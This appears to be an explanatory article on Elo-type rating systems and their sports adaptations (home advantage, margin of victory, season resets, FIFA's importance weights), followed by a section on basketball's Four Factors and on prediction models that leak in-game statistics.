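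They split the games at random into two halves and estimated every player's strength from one half. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the other half, once by itself and once with the earlier estimates for both players as extra inputs. If the model were right, the extra inputs could improve the fit only by chance. In six datasets, they improved it by far more than chance would explain. In Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena they didn't, so the researchers tried inputs that allowed a player to do well against some opponents and badly against others. Those improved the fit, so the test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets.

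This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the test shows that the model is wrong but not how much the error affects its forecasts. The chess data contained 11.6 million games, enough to detect a tiny departure from the model, and no one thinks a tennis player's strength stays fixed for a whole career.

To measure the loss in accuracy, Tang and colleagues forecast every game from the ones before it. They compared Elo with Glicko and TrueSkill, two similar systems that also track how uncertain each rating is, and with two more flexible methods. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one. The pairwise method uses only past results between the two opponents, and starts by crediting each of them with five imaginary wins. In Hearthstone, the players are types of card deck.

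| | Tennis | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 7,245 | 27 |
| Average games per player | 52.5 | 4,626 |
| Log loss: Elo | 0.6242 | 0.6898 |
| Log loss: Glicko | 0.6232 | 0.6893 |
| Log loss: TrueSkill | 0.6209 | 0.6894 |
| Log loss: Elo2k | 0.6365 | 0.6847 |
| Log loss: pairwise | 0.6820 | 0.6853 |

An Elo-type system (Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill) had the lowest log loss in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, Renju and StarCraft. Plain Elo beat Elo2k in four of those six. Elo2k was slightly ahead in chess (0.6387 to 0.6391) and further ahead in Go (0.6372 to 0.6443), but TrueSkill beat both methods in those two games. On Chatbot Arena, all five methods were within 0.002 of each other. The flexible methods won clearly only in Hearthstone, where even the best forecasts were barely better than a coin toss. Each method's settings were chosen on the same games used to score it, which makes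 all of the methods look somewhat more accurate than they are.

### Games per player

Tang and colleagues explain these results by splitting a method's log loss into two parts. The first is the loss the method would have if its best fixed ratings were chosen in advance. The second is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. A flexible method can reduce the first part by describing the games better, but it has more to learn, which adds to the second.

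The tennis players could form 26 million pairs, but the dataset has only 190,230 matches. Most pairs never met, so the pairwise method usually gives both players a 50% chance. Elo learns only one number per player, and each match adds information about both players. Hearthstone has only 351 possible pairs of decks and 62,453 games, or about 178 games per pair, so the pairwise method can learn how each deck does against every other.

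The same thing happened in simulated games that did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, Elo forecast better than the flexible methods. With the same number of games among only 100 players, the flexible methods could do better. Elo also did much better than Elo2k when the simulated players' strengths changed over time.

Elo's performance with few games has a mathematical guarantee. If the K-factor shrinks at a suitable rate, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T is the number of games. This holds even if strengths change or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But it only guarantees that Elo will eventually forecast about as well as those fixed ratings, which may not be very good.

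The probability can also be wrong because of who plays whom. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and both would beat player 5 in 99%. Player 3 plays only player 5 and gets a very high rating. Player 2 plays only player 1, who nearly always wins, and player 4, whom player 2 beats 70% of the time. Players 4 and 5 are almost equal, so player 2's rating ends up only a little above theirs. The formula would then give player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 40%. This is much less of a problem in a league where every team plays all the others. If every pairing is equally likely, Elo ranks players in the long run by their average win rates.

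### Cycles

A single rating can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because if A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's must be above C's. Suppose the usual winner of each pairing wins 70% of the time, and all three play each other equally often. Each then wins half of its games, so Elo gives all three about the same rating and every game about a 50% forecast. The log loss of those forecasts is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a forecaster who knew the 70% probabilities.

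Elo2k can represent cycles because it gives each player two lists of numbers, which work like skills and weaknesses. It forecasts a game by matching each player's skills against the opponent's weaknesses. This suits Hearthstone, where the players are types of deck and a type can do well against some types and badly against others. Elo2k had the lowest log loss on Hearthstone.

Cycles are hard to find in most sports because the same opponents rarely meet. The 30 NBA teams form 435 pairs and play 1,230 regular-season games, fewer than three per pair. In Tang and colleagues' data, the flexible methods typically did worse than Elo until there were about 1,000 games for every player. For 30 teams that would be 30,000 games, or more than 24 regular seasons, and no team keeps the same players that long.

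## Where is Elo used beyond chess, and what had to be changed?

Adaptations of Elo to other sports, such as basketball and football, keep the basic update but adjust for factors that chess lacks. They alter the rating gap to account for home advantage, the K-factor to account for margin of victory, or the ratings between seasons to account for roster changes.

The changes that make sense depend on whether the publisher wants to rank teams or forecast games. Holý and Černý argue that a ranking should above all be fair. They call it unsportsmanlike to pull ratings back toward an average, because this presumes how a team will do before it has played, and they think adjusting for home advantage is also unfair. A forecaster can set fairness aside and keep whatever improves the predictions. Most of the systems below are forecasting tools, and the main exception is FIFA's ranking.

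### Home advantage

Forecasters usually handle home advantage by adding a fixed number of points, H, to the home side's rating when they calculate the expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + H)/400))

D is the home side's rating minus the visitors'. With H = 100, a home team facing an equally rated opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, and the visitors have 0.36. The rating update uses the same expected scores. With K = 20, the home team gains 7 points if it wins and loses 13 if it doesn't, so a team can't raise its rating just by playing more home games.

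FiveThirtyEight, a data-journalism site, used Elo to forecast games in several American leagues. In the NBA, it added 100 points to the home team's rating, according to *How to build an NBA Elo rating system*, a guide that reproduces its formulas in code. It added 50 in hockey, according to Neil Paine, who built the hockey ratings, and 24 in baseball, according to *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (2025).

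The website Football Club Elo Ratings, which covers European clubs, uses a different H for each league. It raises a league's H when home teams do better than expected and lowers it when they do worse. *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments* (Csató, Fűrész and Havran, 2026) lists some of these values, and the table shows what they imply for two equal teams.

| Ratings | Home advantage | Home side's expected score |
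|---|---|---|
| Baseball, FiveThirtyEight | 24 | 0.53 |
| Hungarian football, June 2026 | 46.6 | 0.57 |
| Hockey, FiveThirtyEight | 50 | 0.57 |
| Scottish football, June 2026 | 66.5 | 0.59 |
| NBA, FiveThirtyEight | 100 | 0.64 |
| Hungarian football, March 1980 | 156.5 | 0.71 |

The NBA figure for home advantage looks too high. *FiveThirtyEight's Elo Ratings and Logistic Regression*, a 2019 blog post that rebuilds the ratings, notes that home teams won about 60% of games, which corresponds to an advantage of about 70 points. But the rebuilt ratings gave good forecasts with any value from 50 to 150 points.

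Using a single H for a whole league also assumes that every team benefits equally from playing at home. Csató and colleagues tested this indirectly in Hungary, Scotland and Serbia, where each pair of teams meets only once during part of the season, so some teams get an easier set of home games. They used Elo, with the same home advantage for every team, to calculate how much each schedule should have helped, and found no significant effect on points won. They conclude that either the unfairness is too small to matter or the usual way of modeling home advantage should be reconsidered. The first explanation seems more likely, because the typical schedule effect was only 0.8 percentage points of expected score, or about 0.025 league points per match, while luck alone moves a team's average over 11 matches by about 0.4 points.

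Silver now publishes ratings in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin, that estimate home advantage separately for each team. *Introducing COOPER* describes its college basketball ratings, which also add 5 × ∛m points when the visitors have traveled m miles, or 50 points for a 1,000-mile trip. The effect of travel was much larger until the 1980s. For national football teams, the newsletter's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* adds altitude, and Bolivia has the largest home advantage. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) gives every home team 100 points in ordinary matches but treats all World Cup matches as neutral, including those of the host nations.

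### Margin of victory

Plain Elo ignores the margin of victory, so many later systems multiply K by a number that grows with the margin. According to *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (2018), this method appeared in football, and FiveThirtyEight then adapted it for the NBA and the NFL, the main American football league. The football version is that of the World Football Elo Ratings, a website that rates men's national teams with a method Bob Runyan developed in 1997. It uses the ordinary K for draws and one-goal wins, and multiplies K by 1.5 for a two-goal win and 1.75 for a three-goal win. The multiplier rises by 0.125 for each additional goal.

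FiveThirtyEight's NBA formula, as the guide gives it, is:

K = 20 × (M + 3)^0.8 / (7.5 + 0.006 × L)

M is the margin of victory. L is the winner's rating lead before the game, including home advantage, and is negative if the underdog won.

| Margin | K, even game | K, favorite by 200 wins | K, underdog by 200 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 21 | 18 | 25 |
| 20 | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| 30 | 44 | 38 | 52 |

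The exponent of 0.8 makes each extra point count slightly less than the one before. Favorites tend to win by more than underdogs do, so the ratings of good teams would be inflated without the term containing L.

Suppose a team is rated 200 points above its opponent and its rating is exactly right, so it wins 76% of such games. Its average margin is 13 points when it wins and 8 when it loses. Without the L term, K would be about 25 after a win and 18 after a loss. The team would gain 5.9 rating points for each win and lose 13.8 for each loss, an average gain of 1.2 per game, so its rating would keep rising even though the team wasn't improving. With the L term, K is 21.1 after a win and 21.6 after a loss, and the average change is only −0.1.

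Paine calls this problem autocorrelation, because without the correction a team whose rating had just risen would tend to rise again. His hockey formula has a similar correction. It starts with a K of 6 and, for equal teams, multiplies it by 0.80 after a one-goal win and 1.73 after a four-goal win. He also tried treating overtime wins differently from one-goal wins in regular time, but that didn't help predict later games.

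A multiplier like this is an ad hoc fix, and *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* points out that it has no obvious form and doesn't forecast the score. An alternative is to update ratings using the actual and expected margin instead of the actual and expected result. Holý and Černý derive such a rule for goals. They assume that each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average that depends on the rating gap. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then proportional to the actual goal difference minus the expected one. This rule needs no correction for favorites, because a strong team is already expected to win by more. *Beyond Winning* (2025) applies the same idea to the NBA.

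Under that rule a team can win and still lose rating points. As a compromise, the PELE ratings give each further goal less weight. The second goal of a winning margin counts half as much as the first and the third a third as much, so a 3–0 win counts as 1.83 goals. Silver Bulletin's reason is that a team leading 3–1 may sensibly stop attacking, so the final margin is a weaker measure of its strength.

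Using the margin of victory seems to improve basketball forecasts only slightly. A blogger who rebuilt FiveThirtyEight's NBA ratings scored them on a mixture of accuracy and calibration, and they got 75.6 out of 100 both with and without the margin. *Beyond Winning* reports that its margin-based ratings had a Brier score 1.54% lower than that of TrueSkill, which uses only results.

### New seasons

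An NBA team can lose its best player in July and start the next season with the rating he earned for it. The league also has a draft, in which weak teams generally choose first among the new players, so bad teams tend to improve and good ones to slip back. FiveThirtyEight therefore moved every team a quarter of the way toward the average before each season:

new rating = 0.75 × old rating + 0.25 × 1505

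A team that finished on 1700 would restart on 1651, and one that finished on 1300 would restart on 1351. The gap between them shrinks from 400 to 300 points, and the stronger team's expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.85. The target is 1505 because teams joining the league start well below average, and the extra points keep the overall average near 1500.

The right starting rating for a new team can change with the rules of the league. Paine gave new hockey teams 1380 until the league introduced a salary cap in 2005, and now uses 1490 for teams that joined under the cap. Since the cap, established clubs have sometimes left good but expensive players for a new team to take, and the Vegas Golden Knights reached the championship final in their first season, 2017–18.

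College basketball has no draft, and strong programs can recruit well every year, so COOPER moves men's teams' ratings 30% of the way toward the average of their conference, the group of colleges they mostly play. It then adjusts them using preseason polls of coaches and journalists. It moves women's ratings only 20%, probably because players can't join the WNBA, the women's professional league, until they are 22, so teams stay together longer. Paine's *2025-26 NBA Elo Forecast and Player Ratings* (2025) combines the usual move toward the average with preseason betting odds, and keeps separate ratings for the regular season and the playoffs.

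Another approach is to give early-season games more weight. Johnsson (2019), in *A Simple Improvement to FiveThirtyEight's NBA Elo Model*, added a multiplier to K that starts high each autumn and shrinks after every 100 games played in the league. Over 11,578 games from 2010 to 2018, the modified model beat the original in six of nine seasons. Its advantage was clear in a statistical comparison, but log loss improved by less than 0.001 per game, and Johnsson chose the settings using the same games he tested them on. COOPER makes a similar but larger adjustment, using a K of up to 110 early in the season and lowering it to 55 by about a team's 15th game.

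The forecasts are not very sensitive to any of these choices. In the 2019 rebuild of FiveThirtyEight's ratings, forecasts were good whether each team kept 50%, 75% or 95% of its rating, and whether the K-factor was 20, 35 or 50.

### Newcomers and uncertain ratings

Tennis has no league-wide season to reset, but its players differ enormously in experience. Xie and Muppidi (2026), in *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match*, rate professional men and women to get a starting forecast that they update during the match. Everyone begins on 1500, and K depends on m, the number of matches the player has already completed:

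K = 250 / (m + 5)^0.4

| Matches already played | K |
|---|---|
| 0 | 131 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 500 | 21 |

If a debutant beats a veteran of 500 matches and both are rated 1500, the debutant gains 66 points and the veteran loses 10. The reasoning is the same as for newcomers in chess. But K depends only on the number of matches played, so an experienced player who returns after two years of injury has the same small K as before, although the old rating may no longer be accurate.

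Glicko, devised by the statistician Mark Glickman, deals with this by giving every player a second number, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. It shrinks as a player competes and grows during a break, and a more uncertain rating moves further after each result. A later version, Glicko-2, adds a third number for how erratic a player's results are. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, set out its formula for the expected score, which in Elo's units is:

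E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gD/400)), where g = 1 / √(1 + 3u²/π²)

Here u is the opponent's rating deviation divided by 173.7. If the opponent's rating is certain, g is 1 and this is the Elo formula, so a player 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76. Against a newcomer with a deviation of 350, g is 0.67 and the same player's expected score is 0.68.

Another way to handle a new season is to increase the uncertainty in a club's rating. Nguyen and Tran apply Glicko-2 to English Premier League clubs, and after each summer and each transfer window they can increase a club's rating deviation as well as adjust its rating, so that its next few results count for more. With this and several other football adjustments, including home advantage and a model of draws, they got a Brier score 4% lower than with standard Glicko-2.

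Language models, which people now rank by voting on pairs of their answers, pose the opposite problem, since a fixed version of a model doesn't improve or decline between votes. The order of the votes therefore carries no information, but it would still change the models' Elo ratings, as it did for Anna and Ben. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that ranks 47 models by 20,832 votes from researchers, who compare answers to questions about scientific literature. Like Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so that their order doesn't affect the ratings. The results still appear on an Elo scale and are commonly called Elo ratings, but they are meant to rank the models, and forecasting the next vote is only a by-product.

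### Important matches

A national football team may field its reserves in a friendly and its best players at a World Cup. FIFA's ranking of men's national teams, which switched to an Elo formula in 2018, therefore gives some matches a larger K than others. In the formula that FIFA published, I is the importance of the match, W the result and D the rating gap:

new rating = old rating + I × (W − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/600))

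FIFA's ranking multiplies the difference between a team's actual and expected result by a weight for the importance of the match. The weight is 5 for a friendly outside the official international match dates, 10 for one within them, 25 for a World Cup qualifier and 60 for a World Cup match from the quarter-finals on. In FIFA's example, a team rated 1300 beats one rated 1500 in a qualifier. Its expected result was 0.32, so it gains 25 × (1 − 0.32) = 17 points. The formula leaves out home advantage and the number of goals.

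Some of the other rules are about fairness. A team that wins a penalty shoot-out gets a W of 0.75 and the loser gets 0.5, and no team loses points in the knockout rounds of a major tournament, so that reaching them can't lower a team's ranking. These rules increase the total number of points. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, counted 124 matches between June 2018 and October 2021 in which they applied, which together added 1,739 points to an initial total of 254,680. FIFA's old system averaged points per match, so teams could protect their position by avoiding friendlies, and FIFA also wanted to remove that incentive. The ranking matters because FIFA uses it to decide which teams meet in a tournament's early rounds.

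The World Football Elo Ratings use importance weights too, but add the other adjustments:

new rating = old rating + K × G × (W − E)

K runs from 20 for a friendly to 60 for a World Cup match, and G is the goal multiplier described above. E uses the usual scale of 400 and adds 100 points to the home team's rating. In early October 2026 the site ranked Spain first with 2287 points and Argentina second with 2175. On neutral ground, Spain's expected score against Argentina would be 1 / (1 + 10^(−112/400)) = 0.66, counting a draw as half a win. Spain would gain 60 × 1.5 × 0.34 = 31 points for winning 2–0 at a World Cup, and 7 for winning a neutral friendly 1–0. FIFA's ranking of 18 November also had these teams first and second, but only 38 points apart. On FIFA's scale of 600, Spain's expected score would be 0.54.

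To test whether importance weights improve forecasts, Szczecinski and Roatis computed ratings over 2,964 international matches using different weights. They measured the average squared difference between the expected score and the result over the second half of the matches.

| Importance weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| FIFA's, from 5 to 60 | 0.1295 |
| FIFA's, all multiplied by 2.4 | 0.1262 |
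| 55 for every match | 0.1262 |
| Best value for each type of match | 0.1250 |

FIFA's relative weights for different types of match predicted results no better than equal weights. Larger rating updates helped, perhaps partly because the ratings were still settling. Even the best-fitting weights improved the forecasts very little, and those for rare types of match, such as late World Cup games, were based on too few matches to trust. Szczecinski and Roatis conclude that the weights are counterproductive for prediction and that adding home advantage and a proper model of draws would help more. The international volleyball federation also weights matches, by what it calls their prestige, and *FIVB ranking* (2024) cites the football result as a reason to test such weights instead of assuming them.

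Silver Bulletin found, in almost 50,000 international matches, that friendlies predict other friendlies well, while World Cups and continental championships are better at predicting one another. Because most matches are minor, a test on all matches will make friendlies look valuable. PELE therefore weights matches by importance, but its largest weight is only about three times its smallest, compared with twelve times for FIFA. A moderate weighting like PELE's seems sensible for forecasting a World Cup. FIFA has a further reason to use steep weights, because it wants to reward teams that succeed in the hardest competitions, whether or not this improves forecasts.

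### Mixed systems

Silver Bulletin introduced COOPER in the 2025–26 season to forecast college basketball, mainly the NCAA tournament, the national championship held each March. College teams vary widely in quality and many never play each other, so correcting for the strength of opponents is essential. Like Elo, COOPER does this by updating ratings after each game, but most of the update comes from the margin of victory. In the men's game, one point on the scoreboard equals about 28.5 rating points, so a team rated 100 points higher than its opponent is favored by three or four points.

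After each game, COOPER compares the actual margin with the expected one. It also gives credit for winning, worth about six points of margin, measured against the team's pregame chance of winning. If a team favored by four points, with a 65% chance of winning, wins by one, it loses three points for the margin and gains about two (6 × 0.35) for the win, so its rating drops slightly. Silver Bulletin's previous system always rewarded a win, even when a 35-point favorite won by a single point, and Silver came to think this threw away information.

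COOPER also gives less weight to games it predicts will be lopsided and more to conference and tournament games. It tracks how high-scoring each team's games are, because upsets are more likely in high-scoring games when the expected margin is the same. A team expected to beat an average opponent 65–55 will win more often than one expected to win 90–80.

PELE departs further from Elo by using information from outside the matches. National teams play few important games and have no break between seasons when their ratings could be reset, so PELE moves each rating slightly every day toward the level that the players' transfer-market values and ages suggest. A team can still move its rating away from that level by winning repeatedly, but the rating stays closer to it if the team rarely plays.

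For the NCAA tournament, Silver Bulletin accounts for injuries and blends COOPER with an outside system. For men, that system is Ken Pomeroy's ratings, which estimate how many points a team would outscore its opponents by per 100 possessions. COOPER gets five-eighths of the weight and Pomeroy three-eighths. Silver chose Pomeroy partly because he considers the ratings among the most rigorous available and partly to save work on the day the bracket comes out. The two systems are highly correlated, so the blend probably changes most forecasts only a little.

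## What do box-score statistics and Oliver's Four Factors measure?

A box score is the table of counts that a league publishes for each basketball game. Poropudas and Halme (2026), in *Decomposing Basketball Team Efficiency Using the Four Factors and Shapley Values*, work through one from the first game of the 2025 NBA Finals, which the Indiana Pacers won 111–110 against the Oklahoma City Thunder with a last-second shot. These are the main team totals:

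| | Indiana | Oklahoma City |
|---|---|---|
| Shots attempted | 82 | 98 |
| Shots made | 39 | 39 |
| Three-pointers among them | 18 | 11 |
| Free throws attempted | 21 | 24 |
| Free throws made | 15 | 21 |
| Offensive rebounds | 16 | 14 |
| Turnovers | 24 | 6 |
| Points | 111 | 110 |

A made shot, or field goal, is worth two points, or three from beyond an arc painted on the floor. Free throws, which a player takes unguarded after certain fouls, are worth one point each, and the box score lists them separately. A team gets an offensive rebound when it recovers its own miss, and commits a turnover when it loses the ball without shooting.

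The score follows from the other counts. Indiana's 39 made shots were worth 78 points, its 18 three-pointers added one extra point each, and its 15 made free throws brought the total to 111. It is harder to see why Indiana won, since Oklahoma City took 16 more shots and had 18 fewer turnovers.

### Possessions

Fast teams record higher totals than slow ones, so analysts divide those totals by possessions. A possession starts when a team gains the ball and ends when it scores, turns the ball over, or misses and the other side gets the rebound. An offensive rebound continues the same possession. Teams alternate possessions, so both have nearly the same number in a game. *A Starting Point for Analyzing Basketball Statistics* (Kubatko, Oliver and colleagues, 2007) calls this fact central to basketball analysis. The team that scores more points per possession therefore nearly always wins.

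Box scores don't list possessions, but the other counts give a good estimate:

possessions = shots attempted + turnovers − offensive rebounds + 0.425 × free throws attempted

Only a fraction of free throws count as possessions because they usually come in pairs, and only the last of a pair can end a possession. The usual multiplier, 0.44, comes from NBA games from 2003 to 2006. Poropudas and Halme found 0.425 for 2024–25. Indiana had 82 + 24 − 16 + 0.425 × 21 = 98.9 possessions and Oklahoma City had 100.2. Their efficiency, or points per 100 possessions, was 112.2 for Indiana and 109.8 for Oklahoma City.

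### The four ratios

Dean Oliver broke efficiency down into shooting, turnovers, offensive rebounding and free throws. In *Roboscout and the Four Factors of Basketball Success* (Oliver, 2004), he argues that a full description of winning needs at least four factors, and that these four are largely independent skills. The usual formulas are:

- effective field-goal percentage = (shots made + 0.5 × three-pointers made) / shots attempted
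- turnover rate = turnovers / possessions
- offensive-rebound share = offensive rebounds / (offensive rebounds + the opponent's defensive rebounds)
- free-throw rate = free throws made / shots attempted

The first formula weights a three-pointer 1.5 times as heavily as a two-pointer because it is worth 1.5 times as many points. Poropudas and Halme replace the third formula with offensive rebounds divided by the team's missed shots, which is nearly the same.

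| | Indiana | Oklahoma City | NBA average, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective field-goal percentage | (39 + 9) / 82 = 58.5% | (39 + 5.5) / 98 = 45.4% | 54.3% |
| Turnover rate | 24 / 98.9 = 24.3% | 6 / 100.2 = 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Offensive-rebound share | 16 / 43 = 37.2% | 14 / 59 = 23.7% | 28.8% |
| Free-throw rate | 15 / 82 = 0.183 | 21 / 98 = 0.214 | 0.189 |

Indiana shot much better and recovered more of its misses, while Oklahoma City rarely turned the ball over. Sources define the factors slightly differently. Basketball Reference's *Four Factors* doesn't subtract offensive rebounds when calculating turnover rate, which would put Indiana's at about 21%.

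These numbers describe both offense and defense in a single game, because the shooting percentage that Indiana allowed is also the one that Oklahoma City achieved. Over a season a team faces many opponents, so describing its play takes eight numbers: its own four factors and the four it allows. Basketball Reference uses the 2004–05 Phoenix Suns as an example. Their effective field-goal percentage was 53.4%, and their opponents' was only 47.8%, which the Suns' own four factors would not show. The Suns also made more free throws per shot, 0.222 to 0.176. Turnovers were about even. The Suns were worse at rebounding, recovering 27.5% of their own misses while opponents recovered 31.7% of theirs, but they still outscored opponents by about seven points a game.

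### From the factors to points

Poropudas and Halme derive a formula that turns the factors into efficiency. In words, it is:

points per possession = (1 − turnover rate) × points per shot / possessions per shot

Points per shot is twice the effective field-goal percentage plus the free-throw rate, or 1.35 for Indiana. Possessions per shot, excluding possessions that ended in turnovers, is 1, minus offensive rebounds per shot, plus 0.425 times free throws attempted per shot. For Indiana this is 1 − 16/82 + 0.425 × 21/82 = 0.91. Indiana therefore scored 1.35 / 0.91 = 1.48 points per possession without a turnover. It avoided a turnover on 75.7% of its possessions, so it scored 0.757 × 1.48 = 1.12 points per possession overall. The same steps give 0.940 × 1.17 = 1.10 for Oklahoma City.

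The formula also uses the ordinary shooting and free-throw percentages, because the number of rebounds available depends on how many shots a team misses. For NBA seasons from 2000 to 2025, its efficiency estimates differed from possession-by-possession counts by an average of only 0.19 points per 100 possessions.

Because the factors multiply, the cost of a turnover depends on how well the team shoots. If an otherwise average team had lost the ball as often as Indiana did, it would have scored 13.2 fewer points per 100 possessions than average. For a team that shot and rebounded like Indiana, the difference between its turnover rate and an average one was worth 14.6 points. Poropudas and Halme deal with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They change the factors from the league average to the team's own figures one at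 a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and average the effect of each factor. The four contributions then add up exactly to the gap between the team's efficiency and the league's. Rounded, they are:

| Points per 100 possessions against an average team | Indiana | Oklahoma City | Indiana's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | +7.0 | −14.6 | +21.6 |
| Turnovers | −13.9 | +10.6 | −24.5 |
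| Offensive rebounding | +5.4 | −3.4 | +8.8 |
| Free throws | −1.2 | +2.2 | −3.5 |
| Total | −2.7 | −5.1 | +2.4 |

Indiana's shooting and rebounding slightly outweighed its turnovers. Oliver's newer system for the broadcaster ESPN, which uses a record of every play, gives a similar breakdown for this game: +18.6 for shooting, −20.4 for turnovers, +7.8 for rebounding and −4.7 for free throws.

Teams can reach the same efficiency in different ways. In 2024–25 the Milwaukee Bucks and Houston Rockets both scored about 116 points per 100 possessions. Milwaukee gained 3.9 points from shooting and lost 3.7 from offensive rebounding, while Houston lost 3.3 from shooting and gained 4.9 from rebounding. On the *four factors* page of his KenPom college ratings, Pomeroy likewise uses efficiency to measure how good a team is and the factors to explain why.

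### How much does each factor matter?

Oliver's 2004 article weights the Four Factors on a scale from one to ten: 10 for shooting, 5–6 for turnovers, 4–5 for offensive rebounding and 2–3 for getting to the free-throw line. The midpoints are 44%, 24%, 20% and 11% of the total. Most later writers quote 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, which Basketball Reference calls approximate. Oliver got his weights from a program he called Roboscout, and the article doesn't explain the program's method.

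Others have since published attempts to estimate the weights. Squared2020's *Introduction to Oliver's Four Factors* (2017) fitted a linear regression of NBA teams' 2016–17 wins on all eight factors and compared the sizes of the coefficients. Inpredictable's *How NBA Games Are Won* (2015) quotes weights that the blogger EvanZ got by modeling the margin of victory. It adds its own, based on estimates of how much each play changed the eventual winner's chance of winning. Poropudas and Halme measured how widely each factor's Shapley values varied between teams.

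| | Shooting | Turnovers | Rebounding | Free throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver, as usually quoted | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| EvanZ, margin of victory | 54% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Inpredictable, win probability | 71% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Squared2020, season wins | 46% | 35% | 12% | 7% |
| Poropudas and Halme, 1997–2025 | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| Poropudas and Halme, 2024–25 only | 54% | 17% | 23% | 6% |

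Shooting comes first in every row and free throws last, but the order of turnovers and rebounding depends on the method. Squared2020's weights probably overstate turnovers and understate rebounding, because each coefficient gives the wins from a fixed change in a factor, and some factors vary much more than others. In 2024–25, the gap between the best and worst NBA teams was 13 percentage points for offensive-rebound share but only 5 for turnover rate. Multiplying Squared2020's coefficients by gaps of this kind gives weights of roughly 48%, 26%, 22% and 4%, much closer to Oliver's.

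Inpredictable and Poropudas and Halme both point out that "importance" has no agreed definition, so no single set of weights is correct. The weights also vary by league. Turnovers account for 25% of the variation in the WNBA and 26% in the Euroleague, the top European club competition, compared with 17% in the NBA.

### Explaining a game and forecasting it

All of these weights describe finished games. The factors explain those games very well because they nearly determine the score. EvanZ's model left only 4% of the margin of victory unexplained. Squared2020's regression explained 91% of the variation in season wins, although fitting eight coefficients to only thirty teams inflates that figure. Its author warns that the fit describes the past and that readers shouldn't use the weights to predict the future.

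Forecasters don't have a game's shooting percentages before it is played. Some published NBA "prediction" models use them anyway, and are far more accurate than any real forecast could be. In *Integration of machine learning XGBoost and SHAP models*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several algorithms on 3,710 games from three seasons. The inputs were differences between the home and away teams in shooting percentages, rebounds, turnovers and other statistics from the same game. The best algorithm picked the winner 93.3% of the time using statistics from the whole game, 79.8% using those from the first three quarters, and 72.0% using those from the first half.

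The researchers openly call the full-game version a post-game model, but its 93.3% accuracy measures only how well the statistics reconstruct a known result. It isn't 100% because they had removed the numbers of shots made and attempted, which overlap with the percentages. With the shots, three-pointers and free throws made by each side, they could have added up the score and identified every winner.

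*Stacked ensemble model for NBA game outcome prediction analysis* (He and Choi, 2025) reports an accuracy of 83.27% on games from 2021–22 to 2023–24. Each example paired one team's box score from a game with the result of that game. The inputs included the team's shots, three-pointers and free throws made, which together determine its score, so the model had to estimate whether the opponent had scored fewer points. He and Choi held back a random fifth of the examples for testing, which guards against overfitting. They suggest that the work could help sports bettors, but the model uses statistics that aren't available until the game is over.

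Reviews can make the problem worse by listing such results next to genuine forecasts. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) lists basketball accuracies from 60.8% to 93.2% in one table without marking which models used statistics from the games they were predicting. *Smart Sports Predictions via Hybrid Simulation* (2023) reports that earlier work on NBA games reached 62% to 69%, usually on the second half of a season. An accuracy above 80% is therefore a good reason to check whether the inputs were available before the game.

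### Averages from earlier games

A forecast has to use averages of the four factors from earlier games, because a game's own factors are known only after it is played. Migliorati averages either all of a team's previous games or a fixed number of recent ones. *Descriptive and Predictive Analysis of Euroleague Basketball Games* (2020) restarts its averages each season because the teams change so much, so it leaves out each team's first game of the season. Fully describing a matchup takes sixteen averages, because each team has its own four factors and the four it allows its opponents.

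A team's average statistics are much less informative than its statistics from the game itself because shooting involves so much luck. In He and Choi's data, teams took 88 shots a game and made 47% of them, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points from game to game. If every shot had a 47% chance of going in, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points.

By the same reasoning, luck alone gives a team's effective field-goal percentage a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points in one game and 2.0 points in a ten-game average. The 30 NBA teams' averages over the whole 2024–25 season also had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so after ten games luck distorts a team's shooting average by about as much as teams really differ. The effect of luck falls to 0.7 points only after all 82 games of the regular season.

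Some of the Four Factors are more consistent from season to season than others. *Year-to-Year Four Factor Correlations* (Paine, 2009) compares NBA teams' figures in consecutive seasons since 1973–74. A correlation of 1 means that one season's figures perfectly predict the next season's, and 0 means that they don't help predict them.

| | Team's own | Allowed to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive-rebound share | 0.72 | 0.79 |
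| Turnover rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Effective field-goal percentage | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Free-throw rate | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Shooting matters most in explaining a game, but rebounding is the most consistent from season to season, so weights that explain results well are not necessarily the best for forecasting. The gap between explaining and forecasting is wider for three-pointers. Since 1996–97, the season-to-season correlation has been 0.43 for a team's own three-point percentage and only 0.22 for the percentage it allows. A forecaster who takes last season's opponents' three-point shooting at face value is therefore relying mostly on luck, although changes of players and coaches also lower these correlations.

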